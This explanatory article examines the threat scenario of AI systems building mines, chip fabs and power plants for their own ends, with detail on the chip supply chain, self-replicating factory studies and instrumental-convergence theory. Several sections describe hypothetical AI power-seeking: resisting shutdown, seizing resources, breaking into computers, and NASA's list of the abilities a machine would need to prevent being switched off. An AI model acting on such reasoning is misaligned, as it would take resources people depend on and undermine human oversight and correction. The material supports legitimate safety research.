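# AI systems that mine materials and build chip factories for their own purposes

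## What the scenario says, and what it takes to make a chip

Unrequested expansion occurs when artificial intelligence (AI) systems direct the growth of mines, power plants or factories for ends no person asked them to pursue. In the fullest version, AI systems buy ore and electricity, build chip factories, fill data centres with the new chips and run more copies of themselves there. Those copies then direct the next round of building. Researchers in AI safety, which studies how AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it, discuss this as a threat scenario because it could leave people with less of the electricity, land and metals they depend on. No AI system has yet built a mine or a factory in this way.

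Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once, so a growing population of AI systems eventually needs more of them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on the future of AI, described how AI systems could keep expanding. They could at first make their code more efficient and fit more copies onto the same chips. When those gains ran out, they would have to operate robots that mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, construct buildings for the chips and build power sources to run them. Cotra uses this sequence to define self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that, with their chips, robots and power plants, could keep multiplying if every human died. She thinks today's systems clearly lack the abilities this requires.

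Three conditions have to hold together before an expansion counts as unrequested in this sense:

- AI systems direct a physical expansion. They choose what to build, place the orders and run the plant, and do more than advise an engineer who decides.
- The output serves the AI systems' own goals or their own growth. An automated copper mine that supplies a city's grid does not qualify, however few people work there.
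- No person requested it.

The absence of a request is the hardest of these to apply, because a person can ask for a result without asking for the means. Suppose a firm tells an AI system to shorten the queue for its computing service, and the system sets up a subsidiary that leases a copper deposit, which nobody asked for. A workable test is whether the person who gave the instruction approved the expansion, or would have approved it if they had known about it.

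An AI system's "own purposes" are the goals that its behaviour consistently serves, whether or not the system is conscious. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, similarly defines an agent, loosely, as something that pursues objectives, guided by models of the world. His example is a traveller to New York who buys a flight, checks when it leaves and wakes early to pack. An observer can infer the goal from how these steps fit together, and could confirm it by cancelling the flight and seeing whether the traveller looks for another. A similar check works on a program. If one supplier refuses to sell it computing power and it tries a second and then a third, and puts whatever it gets to the same use, then getting computing power is one of its goals.

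Carlsmith also explains that this matters for safety because a system with a goal may work against people whose efforts stand in the way of that goal. Nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

### Cases that look alike from outside

A visitor to a building site would see the same cranes, lorries and transformers whether people had ordered the work for their own benefit or AI systems had ordered it for theirs.

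| Case | Who asked | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| People order the build-out, as with today's data centres | Technology companies, with money from their investors and customers | The companies, their shareholders and the people who use the services |
| An AI system overshoots a task: told to finish a calculation, it contracts for far more hardware than the calculation needs | A person asked for the task; nobody asked for the scale | The person who set the task, until extra hardware stops helping; after that, no person |
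| An AI system pursues a goal nobody gave it | Nobody | No person, except by accident; the system's goal advances |
| Companies that AI systems run expand because competition rewards growth | Nobody in particular, though the founders may have asked for profit | The companies that grow fastest, and their owners for as long as ownership gives them a real claim on the output |

The present boom is a build-out that people ordered. *Copper in the Age of AI*, a study by the market-data firm S&P Global, attributes half of US economic growth in 2025 to spending on AI, largely on chips, data centres and the electric power systems behind them. The size of an expansion does not show whether anyone requested it. People approved these projects and expect to profit from them, and a neighbour who objects can find out which company to sue.

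An overshoot begins as an ordinary order and becomes unrequested expansion when the construction no longer serves the task as the person who set it intended. This change may not trigger any alarm, and the invoices may look the same before and after it.

Competition among automated companies is harder to classify. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, uses the term "production web" for a network of such companies that supply one another and need no outside input. Each order looks requested because it has a customer, but that customer is another automated company. Carlsmith counts corporations as human agents when people make up a central part of them. He adds that human abilities and values limit such organisations in ways that would not limit a fully non-human corporation. This suggests that a company's growth remains something people asked for as long as people inside or above it can still refuse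 an order and enforce the refusal.

In each case, expansion requires the whole chip supply chain, from ore and quartz through silicon wafers, fabrication, memory and packaging to a powered, working processor.

### Quartz, copper and speciality metals

Chipmaking uses quartz both as a source of silicon and as a material for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon to form ingots. Quartz for silicon is common. *Silicon*, a market summary for the US Geological Survey (USGS), describes the world's resources as abundant and, in most producing countries, adequate for many decades (Schnebele, 2026). Manufacturers make the crucibles from high-purity quartz, which contains less than 100 parts per million of impurities and is much scarcer.

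*Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026), also from the USGS, lists two US producers of high-purity quartz, both around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Prices in 2025 ranged from $500 to $12,000 a tonne, depending on purity and use. Spruce Pine's quartz is more than 99.999% pure. Initial tests on deposits that China announced in April 2025 reportedly showed purities of 99.995% to 99.998%, which means at least twice the impurity. Buyers could use factory-grown quartz crystal instead of mined quartz, but Goodin puts its price at about $200 a kilogram, more than sixteen times the top price of the mined material.

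It is less certain how much the world depends on this one town. Konvoy's *Semiconductor's Reliance on North Carolina* (2026), an investment firm's newsletter, puts the town's share of the quartz that semiconductors require at 70% to 90%. Goodin gives no figure for world production and estimates only that the United States leads. The supply is vulnerable whatever the exact share. Both mining companies closed their sites in September 2024 ahead of Hurricane Helene, and floodwaters then tore out more than 30 miles of the region's only railway line.

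Data centres use a lot of copper to carry electricity. Mugglehead's *S&P Global predicts major rise in copper demand brought on by AI*, a news report on the S&P study, gives 30 to 40 tonnes per megawatt of data-centre capacity. A one-gigawatt site would therefore need 30,000 to 40,000 tonnes, a little over a tenth of one per cent of the copper the world now uses in a year. One such site would not strain the market, but it would compete with growing demand from other uses. S&P Global's *'Substantial Shortfall' in Copper Supply Widens* (2026), the press release for the study, projects that demand will rise by half to 42 million tonnes in 2040 and that supply will fall 10 million tonnes short. Data centres and military spending together account for only 4 million tonnes of the added demand. The release also estimates that a billion humanoid robots, if built, would take another 1.6 million tonnes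 a year.

Large mining companies and Google supported that study. The mining companies have an interest in forecasts of scarcity, although S&P Global claims sole responsibility for the conclusions. The International Energy Agency (IEA) used its own list of mining projects and projects a similar gap, about 25% in 2035. Its previous estimate was around 30%, which fell as companies announced new projects.

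Gallium is constrained in a different way, because spending more money does not easily increase the supply. Manufacturers use it in specialised chips, including some for high-performance computers, and in lasers that send data through optical fibre. China made 99% of the roughly 900 tonnes of primary gallium produced worldwide in 2025, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). At the average US import price of $580 a kilogram, the entire year's output would cost roughly $520 million, a small fraction of the price of a chip factory. But refiners recover gallium mostly while processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 parts per million of it, and the IEA points out that the supply of by-products responds weakly to their own price. Schnebele's figures put capacity at almost twice current output, but nearly all the spare capacity is in China, which banned gallium exports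 to the United States in December 2024 and lifted the ban for one year in November 2025.

Opening a refinery elsewhere takes specialised equipment as well as ore. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports only one or two specialised equipment suppliers for refining ultra-high-purity gallium and making compound semiconductors, which combine gallium with other elements. Refining of indium, which is used in the optical links and some of the solder in data centres, is also concentrated in China. USGS's *Indium* (2026) lists 760 tonnes of refined output for China in 2025 and 180 tonnes for South Korea, the next largest among the producers it names.

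### Polysilicon and wafers

To turn rock into chip material, producers first heat silica with carbon, which removes the oxygen and leaves silicon that is 98% to 99% pure. The German chemical company WACKER says it then reacts this silicon with hydrogen chloride and purifies it by distillation to make polysilicon. Wafer makers melt the polysilicon in quartz crucibles, draw it into large single crystals and slice the crystals into discs.

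Raw silicon is plentiful and cheap, so the obstacle is purifying it. In her market summary, Schnebele counts three polysilicon producers in the United States. The operator of a fourth plant announced at the end of 2024 that it would stop production there. The plant had the equipment and a willing buyer, but it could not meet the buyer's requirements for quality and volume.

China produces almost 80% of the world's silicon materials, including lower grades for steel and aluminium. The market for chip-grade polysilicon is more contested. In *China Plans to Dominate a Key Semiconductor Material*, written for a Washington think tank, Rubin (2025) finds that state support has made Chinese firms dominant in solar-grade polysilicon and that Beijing now wants a larger share of the semiconductor grade. A maker of the chip grade may need the much larger solar trade to be economically viable, tspasemiconductor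 explains in *Beyond Chips*, a newsletter on the industry. An AI system that wanted only chip-grade silicon might therefore end up supporting a solar industry too.

Few firms make wafers. The five largest had about 82% of revenue in 2023, according to MarketPublishers' *Global Silicon Wafer Market 2026 by Manufacturers, Regions, Type and Application*, a commercial market report and not a strong source. Still, wafers do not currently appear to be the tightest constraint on chip production. TechInsights' *Silicon Wafer 300mm Drives Long-Term Growth* (2026) puts total wafer revenue at $13.4 billion in 2025, up only 0.7% although shipments grew faster. Prices were under pressure, which would be unusual in a shortage. The industry body SEMI does report strong demand for the 300-millimetre wafers that AI processors and their memory require, so supply of those may be tighter than the overall figures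 suggest.

### Lithography and the other steps in a fab

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Its machines lay down thin films, print a pattern on them with light, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed and alter the electrical properties of the silicon, and they repeat this cycle many times. The printing step is called lithography, and for the most advanced chips it requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of about 13 nanometres. According to DIGITIMES, a technology news outlet, EUV machines produce this light by firing lasers at droplets of tin tens of thousands of times a second, and mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct it. Each machine is shipped to the customer in dozens of containers.

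ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes EUV machines, according to International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that it sold 17 of them for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each. In July, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 of the standard type that year, planned to raise that capacity by 30% in 2027, and was studying a further 30% increase for 2028. Tom's Hardware calculates that these increases would bring capacity to roughly 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. By October, ASML expected demand to exceed even the expanded capacity in both years.

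Growth of 30% a year is fast for machines this complex, but at that rate output takes about 2.6 years to double. Doubling leading-edge chip production every few months would require either a different source of these machines or a way to make chips without them.

A fab costs far more than any one of the machines in it. *The Silicon Leash*, a personal blog by dnhkng whose figures are best taken as orders of magnitude, estimates that a leading-edge plant costs $20 billion to $40 billion and needs 2 to 10 million gallons of ultrapure water a day, along with hundreds of speciality chemicals. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea buy the same lithography equipment, but according to the blog, more than 90% of TSMC's most advanced chips worked in 2025 and only about half of Samsung's did. Outsiders can rarely verify such figures. The blog's explanation is that TSMC's engineers have learned from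 millions of wafers how their particular machines behave, and have written little of it down. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, also says that much of the industry's knowledge is held in engineers' minds and passed on through apprenticeship. If so, a newcomer with a complete set of blueprints would still produce mostly defective chips. It is an open question how much of this knowledge an AI system could recover from sensor data.

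### Memory and packaging

An AI processor spends much of its time moving data, so it needs very fast memory close by. Manufacturers stack memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory. They then mount the stacks beside the processor on a shared base with extremely fine wiring, a step known as advanced packaging. This step requires finished processors, finished memory and the base that joins them, and a shortage of any one leaves the others unused.

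Memory fabs also compete with processor fabs for lithography machines. heise online's *Lithography systems* (2026) reported that memory makers accounted for most of ASML's revenue from new systems in the first quarter of 2026. Their share was 46% in the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware, and ASML expects its memory-related equipment sales to rise by about 75% over the full year. An expansion that built only processor fabs would soon stall for lack of memory, so it would need machines for both kinds of fab from the same limited supply.

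### Servers, cooling and power

Packaged processors go onto circuit boards, the boards go into servers, and the servers go into halls. The halls need networking, cooling and either a grid connection or their own power plant. Most of this equipment is easier to make than a chip. Electricity is harder to supply, because a finished hall can't run until generators and power lines can feed it. S&P Global expects the world's data centres to reach about 550 gigawatts of installed capacity by 2040, more than five times the 2022 level, while global electricity demand rises by almost half. Demand on that scale can raise prices for other grid users.

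Hardware also wears out. AI Impacts puts the working life of a GPU at about five to seven years, so a data centre has to replace between a seventh and a fifth of its processors every year to stay the same size. An AI system that gained control of a large stock of chips would still depend on someone else's fab to replace them and on people to repair the grid.

### The steps that take years

Chipmakers can add some capacity quickly. ASML sells upgrades that let them expose more wafers on machines they already own, and its next EUV model, due in early 2027, should process up to 260 wafers an hour, up from 230 for the present one. New plants and mines take years. Copper deposits take an average of 17 years to go from discovery to first production, according to S&P Global. The dnhkng blog estimates that a leading-edge fab takes three to five years, a rare-earth processing plant seven to ten, and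 the approval of a new supplier of chip-grade chemicals two to three. ASML is already taking orders for delivery in 2028, and some customers are asking about 2029 and 2030. A builder without access to ASML's machines would have to repeat a development effort that, according to the blog, took 17 years and more than €6 billion.

These periods overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the delay. A chipmaker, for example, orders its machines while its factory is still being built. The periods also have different causes. S&P Global blames slow mines partly on poorer ore and more difficult extraction, which better engineering might ease, and partly on environmental opposition, lengthy judicial reviews and pressure from investors and governments. An AI-run mining company would face the same courts as any other, unless governments waived the rules or the company found a way round them. The IEA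 describes a third cause in refining, where operators need a long time after the equipment arrives to tune the process until the product passes certification for high-tech use.

Buying from existing mines and fabs avoids most of the wait, but it takes output away from other customers. An AI system that had to open its own mines would expand slowly, because the average copper mine starts producing metal two or three GPU lifetimes after the deposit is discovered.

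## 1945 to 1980: theories of industry that reproduces itself

An industry that has to supply itself can grow no faster than the slowest-growing thing it needs. *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), by the mathematician John von Neumann, turned this idea into a theory. Von Neumann first presented it at Princeton in 1932 and published it in German in 1938; the 1945 version is the English translation. The paper describes an ordinary economy with human workers, but it treats goods mainly as things made from one another, so researchers can apply the same mathematics to an industry without people.

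### A greatest possible rate of growth

Von Neumann describes an economy as a list of processes. Each process lasts one period, uses up certain quantities of goods and produces others. A machine is an input and also, slightly more worn, an output. He splits longer projects into one-period steps, so if a period is a year, a copper mine that takes 17 years to open would become 17 processes, each turning a part-built mine into a more finished one.

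An invented example shows how the growth rate follows from such a list. Suppose that in a year a machine can either turn one tonne of steel into two new machines or make two tonnes of steel. An owner with 100 machines and 50 tonnes of steel puts half the machines on each job and ends the year with 200 machines and 100 tonnes of steel. Both amounts have doubled, and the owner can repeat this the next year.

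No other split sustains faster growth. If 60 machines build more machines and 40 make steel, the number of machines rises to 220, but steel rises only from 60 tonnes to 80, so the economy could sustain growth of only a third. If 40 build machines and 60 make steel, steel triples, but the number of machines grows by only 80%.

In general, let α be the factor by which the whole economy grows in one period, and let x₁, x₂ and so on be the intensities at which producers run each process. If process 1 uses a₁ of some good and makes b₁ of it, and so on for the others, then every good has to satisfy

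α(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …) ≤ b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The economy cannot use more of a good in the next period than it made in this one. Von Neumann proved that a greatest growth factor, α, exists and that it depends only on the available processes. He also proved that it equals the interest factor, which is what a borrower owes after one period for each unit borrowed. In the example, the interest rate would be 100% a year. Under his assumptions, ordinary prices lead producers to the most efficient mix of processes, so nobody has to plan for the fastest growth.

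Von Neumann's model makes the strong assumptions that doubling all inputs doubles output, that natural resources and labour can expand without limit, and that people consume only necessities while everything else goes back into production. The labour assumption is false for a human economy, because factories cannot produce workers. It becomes more reasonable if machines do the work, and *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses von Neumann's method to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Natural resources are still limited in such an economy, so the greatest α is an upper limit on growth. It need not exceed 1, because a set of processes that uses up more than it makes will shrink.

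### Machines that build copies of themselves

The growth model leaves open whether a machine can build another as complex as itself. Von Neumann turned to this problem after his work on early electronic computers. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) reviews his answer and the objections he had to meet. One was that a machine can only make something simpler than itself. Another was that a machine needs a description of itself to make a copy, but the description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

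Von Neumann avoided the regress by having the machine use its description in two ways, first as instructions to follow and then as data to copy. He imagined a machine with an arm and a memory tape, surrounded by loose parts. Following the tape, the machine picks up parts, throws back the wrong ones, and joins the right ones together until it has built a second body with a blank tape. It then copies its own tape onto the blank one, without interpreting it, and switches the new machine on. The machine can therefore reproduce itself with a constructor, a copier and a description of its body.

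To make this informal account rigorous, von Neumann followed a suggestion from the mathematician Stan Ulam and moved the problem onto a grid like a checkerboard. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. He showed that a pattern on this grid could act as a general-purpose computer, build any machine made from a given set of parts, and so build itself. He left the work as unfinished notes when he died.

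Von Neumann's proof shows that a machine can reproduce itself in principle, but the machine he imagined among loose parts doesn't have to make those parts. How hard it is for a machine to reproduce itself depends on what its surroundings already supply. The NASA team pointed out that reproduction would be very easy for a robot that only had to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished robot. An AI system that buys finished GPUs and installs copies of itself on them is close to that case, and very far from an industry that makes its own chips starting from quartz.

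### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, NASA brought together 18 university educators and 15 of its own engineers for ten weeks to study how machine intelligence could serve space missions. One team designed a factory that could reproduce itself on the Moon, where human workers would be expensive and in danger. The study's engineering section, *Feasibility*, describes a "seed" of 100 tonnes that would unfold into a disc 120 metres across and grow outwards.

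Five paving robots would use focused sunlight to melt lunar soil into basalt slabs for a floor. Mining robots, modified front loaders, would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and carry it to two chemical plants. The plants would separate the minerals and use hydrofluoric acid to extract metals and other elements. A fabrication section would cast parts, mostly in aluminium or magnesium, and finish them with lasers. Assembly robots would join the parts into new machines under a roof of solar cells that would spread as the factory grew. A central computer would coordinate all this.

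The seed was to make its own mass in components every working year. This replication time was a "strawman", a provisional figure for the team to work with. The team also chose the seed's mass of 100 tonnes, partly because four Apollo missions could have carried very roughly that much to the Moon. They then estimated that a seed able to produce 100 tonnes a year would have a mass of between 63 and 146 tonnes. The estimate is consistent with the assumed figures but too rough to confirm them.

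An appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, estimates whether the factory could work fast enough. It assumes the average part weighs 0.1 kilograms, which gives a million parts. A casting robot that made moulds for 100 parts at a time would have about 52 minutes for each batch, or roughly half a minute per part. The team thought this was feasible because most parts would be simple or have ready-made patterns.

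*Feasibility* projects an output of about a million tonnes a year after ten years, but its table shows that these are working years, equal to 20 calendar years. The solar-powered factory would presumably stand idle during the lunar night. The figure also depends on a "fast-exponential" case in which all existing factories work together on each new one. By the tenth working year, 12,367 factories would have to complete the next in about 43 minutes, less than the time the design allows for a single batch of castings. If each factory built its own copy instead, there would be 512 after ten working years, producing 51,200 tonnes a year.

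### Closure, and what the factory would have to import

Bradley (1980), in *First Attempt To Define A Self-Replicating System*, recalls a member of NASA's advisory council who could not see why the subject called for such caution. "A lathe can produce a lathe, properly operated", the member said, so why not program one to reproduce itself? But a lathe also needs a motor, bearings and electronics, and making each of these requires other machines, which need parts of their own.

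Closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that an industrial system can make for itself. *Feasibility* also counts information, because a factory that depends on outside control is not fully self-reproducing. Engineers raise closure by adding a machine for each missing part and then checking what the new machine needs. The process ends only if each part requires, on average, less than one new kind of part to make it. The world's industry already makes all of its own machines, but with human workers. The team did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

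Full closure would require processing far more raw material than 90% closure. The team calculated that their design, which used 18 chemical elements, would have to process 45 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of factory to obtain all of them. A factory using the 84 elements consumed by US industry would have to process almost 3,000 kilograms. In both cases, between 2 and 14 kilograms would be enough for more than 90% closure. The team concluded that it might well be cheaper to stop at 90% to 95% and bring the rest from Earth.

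Engineers called these imports "vitamin parts". Earlier studies of space factories, which were not designed to reproduce themselves, had estimated closure at 90% to 96%. *Feasibility* suggests that the remaining 4% to 10% might include light items that are hard to make, and lists microelectronics first, then ball bearings and precision instruments.

The lunar seed, however, was supposed to make its own electronics. *Feasibility* lists a 3,000-kilogram electronics plant, although the seed's lower total of 63 tonnes matches the sum of the other parts. The appendix puts the plant at 7,000 kilograms. The full design therefore included electronics manufacturing, but engineers would probably have imported electronics if they had accepted less than full closure.

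Today's EUV machines and fabs are so large that importing looks far more realistic, at least for the processors that AI systems need. The team had not proved that the seed could make all its parts, even for the electronics of 1980. A proof would have required a complete parts list and probably tens of thousands of hours of work.

Even a small share of mass that a factory can't make itself matters, because the imports needed to supply it grow with the factory. A 100-tonne seed factory that doubled every year and made 90% of its own mass would add 100 tonnes in the first year, 10 of them imported. After ten doublings it would weigh 102,400 tonnes, and the next doubling would require 10,240 tonnes of imports.

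| Doublings completed | Mass of the factory (tonnes) | Imports for the next doubling at 90% closure (tonnes) | Imports for the next doubling at 99% closure (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 800 | 80 | 8 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 320 | 32 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 10,240 | 1,024 |

If suppliers can deliver only 100 tonnes a year, the factory at 90% closure can never add more than 1,000 tonnes a year, a limit it reaches soon after its third doubling. From then on it grows by a fixed amount each year, so at 10,000 tonnes it needs another ten years to double. Raising closure to 99% postpones the limit by a little over three years. The limit would arrive sooner if imported parts wore out, because some deliveries would have to replace them instead of going into new machines.

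On Earth, an industry that reproduces itself can buy the parts it cannot make, but its growth is then limited by how fast its suppliers grow. If an automated industry made everything except EUV lithography machines, it could outbid other customers for a while, but eventually its stock of those machines could grow no faster than their makers' output allowed. Mass is a poor measure of this dependence, because the missing part may weigh almost nothing.

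Designers can also deliberately make self-replicating machines depend on outside supplies. *To evolve or not to evolve*, a later paper on self-replicating lunar machines, proposes that Earth should control the supply of sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon. Withholding them would stop further replication.

### Human plans and machine interests

The 1980 factory was meant to carry out human plans. It would grow until its capacity met demand and then switch to making useful products. People could override its control system, limit the number of copies in advance or cut the power by remote signal. *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the study's closing section, urged NASA to have a factory working on the Moon early in the 21st century, for the benefit of all mankind, but NASA has not built one.

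Writers in every decade from the 1910s onwards feared that machines with other goals could displace biological life, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. The NASA team also warned that a replicating system released on Earth could compete with people for energy and living space or smother them in its waste. They thought that a fully automated national industry would, for practical purposes, be such a system.

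Their most specific argument drew on evolutionary biology. A machine might begin to concentrate on copying itself and neglect the work people want from it. If its copies inherit the same program, they will multiply faster than machines that still do their jobs, and may soon dominate the population. The first such machine could acquire this goal by accident. The argument holds only if programs vary from one generation to the next and people fail to remove the faulty machines.

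The team also asked what a machine would need to prevent people from switching it off. They named four abilities: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and rebuilding its own hardware. They thought a machine lacking even one of these probably could not do it, but they did not know whether all four would be enough. They had little time for such questions, and *Issues And Concepts For Further Consideration*, an appendix to the study, leaves open whether the interests of very advanced machines would diverge from those of people. Later work gave a fuller account of why a machine built for an ordinary task might seek factories of its own.

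## 1965 to 2024: why an AI might want mines and chip factories nobody asked for

The NASA team feared that an accident in a machine's program might lead it to concentrate on copying itself. Later writers argued that no accident is necessary, because a machine with an ordinary goal, such as winning at chess, could seek more machines, materials and energy to help it win.

Part of this argument is older than the NASA study. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He described what machines could do, but researchers didn't give a general account of why machines might want mines or factories until four decades later.

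### A means to many ends

An instrumental goal is one a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal, as a person might want money to buy a house. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share several such goals. He called them drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference transcript, applies the argument to a chess-playing robot that takes whatever actions are most likely to win games. It can't win games if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to improve its code and hardware, which would help in every later game, and to gather space, time, matter and usable energy, which help with almost any goal. The goal of winning at chess includes no concern for whom the robot harms. Omohundro concludes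 that unless people design the robot very carefully, it will try to break into other computers, copy itself and steal resources.

Whether a chess robot has much use for a chip factory depends largely on how its designers define its goal. If the goal is to raise the number in an internal register that counts wins, the robot can raise the number directly without playing chess, so it would have much less use for the factory.

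*Instrumental convergence*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates why different goals might lead to mines. Explorers who found a huge alien structure of pipes and high-voltage cables could guess that it served some purpose without knowing whether the aliens made cars or computers. Making either might require mining materials in one place and moving them efficiently to another. Different goals share fewer needs further along the chip supply chain, because almost any factory can use copper but only makers of advanced chips can use an EUV machine. The finished chips are widely useful again, since computing power helps with planning for almost any goal.

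The philosopher Nick Bostrom added the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have more or less any final goal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he called it "infrastructure profusion" when an AI turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal and so prevents humanity from realising most of what it could have valued. In his best-known example, an AI that manages a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then growing portions of the observable universe into paperclips. In an earlier version, from 2003, the AI turns the Earth into paperclip factories. The AI doesn't hate people or misunderstand its instructions in either version. The examples show what could follow from a goal with no upper limit, and Bostrom did not predict that anyone would build such an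 AI.

He also doubted that an upper limit would solve the problem. An AI that had to make exactly one million paperclips could never be completely sure that it had counted correctly, so it might turn more and more matter into computing hardware to check. Making that hardware is closer to building unrequested chip factories than making paperclips is. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had similarly speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for a proof more efficiently.

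An AI would keep checking endlessly only if it had an unusual kind of goal. Suppose each count has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance that five counts are all wrong is one in a thousand trillion. A system would stop there if it gave even slight weight to the time or resources it used. It would have a reason to build chip factories for further checks only if it gave no weight to resources and still valued a tiny gain in certainty.

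### Taking from one region to serve another

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI. They imagine a universe of separate regions. At each step an agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each, which changes the region and may use up or produce resources. The agent's utility, a number that measures how well the outcome serves its goal, is the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states:

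U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent always finds and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there.

The results concern a "cheap lunch", a plan within one region that needs some resources at first but eventually returns them and produces something extra. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make and later return it. Let u be the value of the best result the agent can achieve elsewhere without taking anything from a region it is indifferent to. If a cheap lunch in that region supplies the resources for a plan that achieves more than u, then every best plan takes resources from the region. A further theorem covers an agent that does care about the region, but by no more than some amount Δ. It still takes the resources if they allow a result elsewhere with a value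 greater than u + Δ.

Suppose an agent runs a data centre beside farmland and can achieve an outcome worth at most 100 without using the fields. Covering them with solar panels would raise this to 130, after subtracting the value of the resources used to build the panels. If the agent is indifferent to the fields, it covers them. If keeping them intact is worth 20 to the agent, it still covers them, because 130 is more than 100 + 20. If keeping them intact is worth 40 and the agent has no other plan to choose from, it leaves them alone. An agent's concern for people's land therefore protects the land only when that concern outweighs what the agent could gain by using it.

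Benson-Tilsen and Soares also built a toy world of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or permanently scrambled. The agent can scramble a bit to gain a unit of energy or spend a unit to flip a bit, and it scores points for every 1, weighted by region. If a region has no weight and there are enough 0s to flip elsewhere, the agent scrambles all of that region's bits, or all but one. If the region has weight, the agent sets bits to 1 and scrambles others for energy, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, people who lived in the region and preferred a different pattern would not get it.

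The theorems are easy to prove, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they will seem trivial to anyone who already accepts Omohundro's argument. They are useful because they show what the argument assumes. The agent never makes a planning error, which no real system could manage, and it stands outside the universe it acts on. The theorems describe what an ideal maximiser would do, but they cannot show when a limited system would begin to do the same.

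Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, describe what a model would need in order to test arguments of this kind. People and their welfare should arise from simpler parts of the model rather than appear as ready-made labels. The agent should also have some realistic way around its restrictions, such as copying itself or tampering with a barrier. The toy world meets neither condition, because it contains people only by stipulation and has no barriers. Kovarik and his colleagues take no position on whether the risk is real, but they suspect that a model meeting all their conditions might be too complex to solve.

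### Keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues published a second formal result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied agents that move between states and collect a reward in each, rather than a world divided into regions. They treated power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and asked how often the best course of action keeps an agent's options open.

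Suppose an agent can go left to one final state, or right to a junction from which it can reach any of three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states, and in 18 of them the highest reward is on the right. An agent that knew the rewards would therefore go right in three quarters of the assignments. Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this for environments with suitable symmetries. The same reasoning applies to shutdown, because a switched-off agent can reach few states.

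The result counts possible reward functions, but engineers do not choose reward functions at random. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this objection in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024). He argues that because the theorem assumes almost nothing about the designers, it shows at most that they need to use some judgement. Showing that good judgement will be too hard would take a separate argument.

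The economist Henry Thompson summarises such an argument in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026). A designer may specify the wrong goal, or an AI may learn a different goal that produces good behaviour during training but bad behaviour afterwards. This is a reason to expect some unintended goals, but not to expect them to be random, so the three-quarters figure from the fork can't be used to estimate how often a trained system would seek power.

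In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. He then asks which choices she is more likely to make than chance alone would suggest. He finds that she is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keep her present desires, or give her more choices later. Contrary to Bostrom, he finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or acquiring resources.

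One reply is that Sia's possible plans may share a first step. Suppose she has ten plans, each equally likely to be the best, and nine begin with getting more computers. Then there is a 90% chance that the best plan begins that way. Gallow accepts that an early step which opens up more choices will belong to more plans. But those choices also make the future less predictable, so his first bias counts against that step. Gallow wrote, in reply to comments on a draft, that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

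Both of these biases seem to favour waiting to build a chip factory. An AI system can use money to buy computing power, copper or legal advice, but once it has spent the money on a fab, the fab can make only one kind of product, and only if the process works. A system that wanted to keep its options open would have more reason to hold cash and rent computers, at least until it needed more chips than it could get in other ways.

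### Useful to have, and worth pursuing

Gallow's more basic objection is that a thing can be useful to have without being worth the trouble of getting. He notes that being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he does not try to become one because he would rather have the time it would take. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop advanced technology would only delay the milk.

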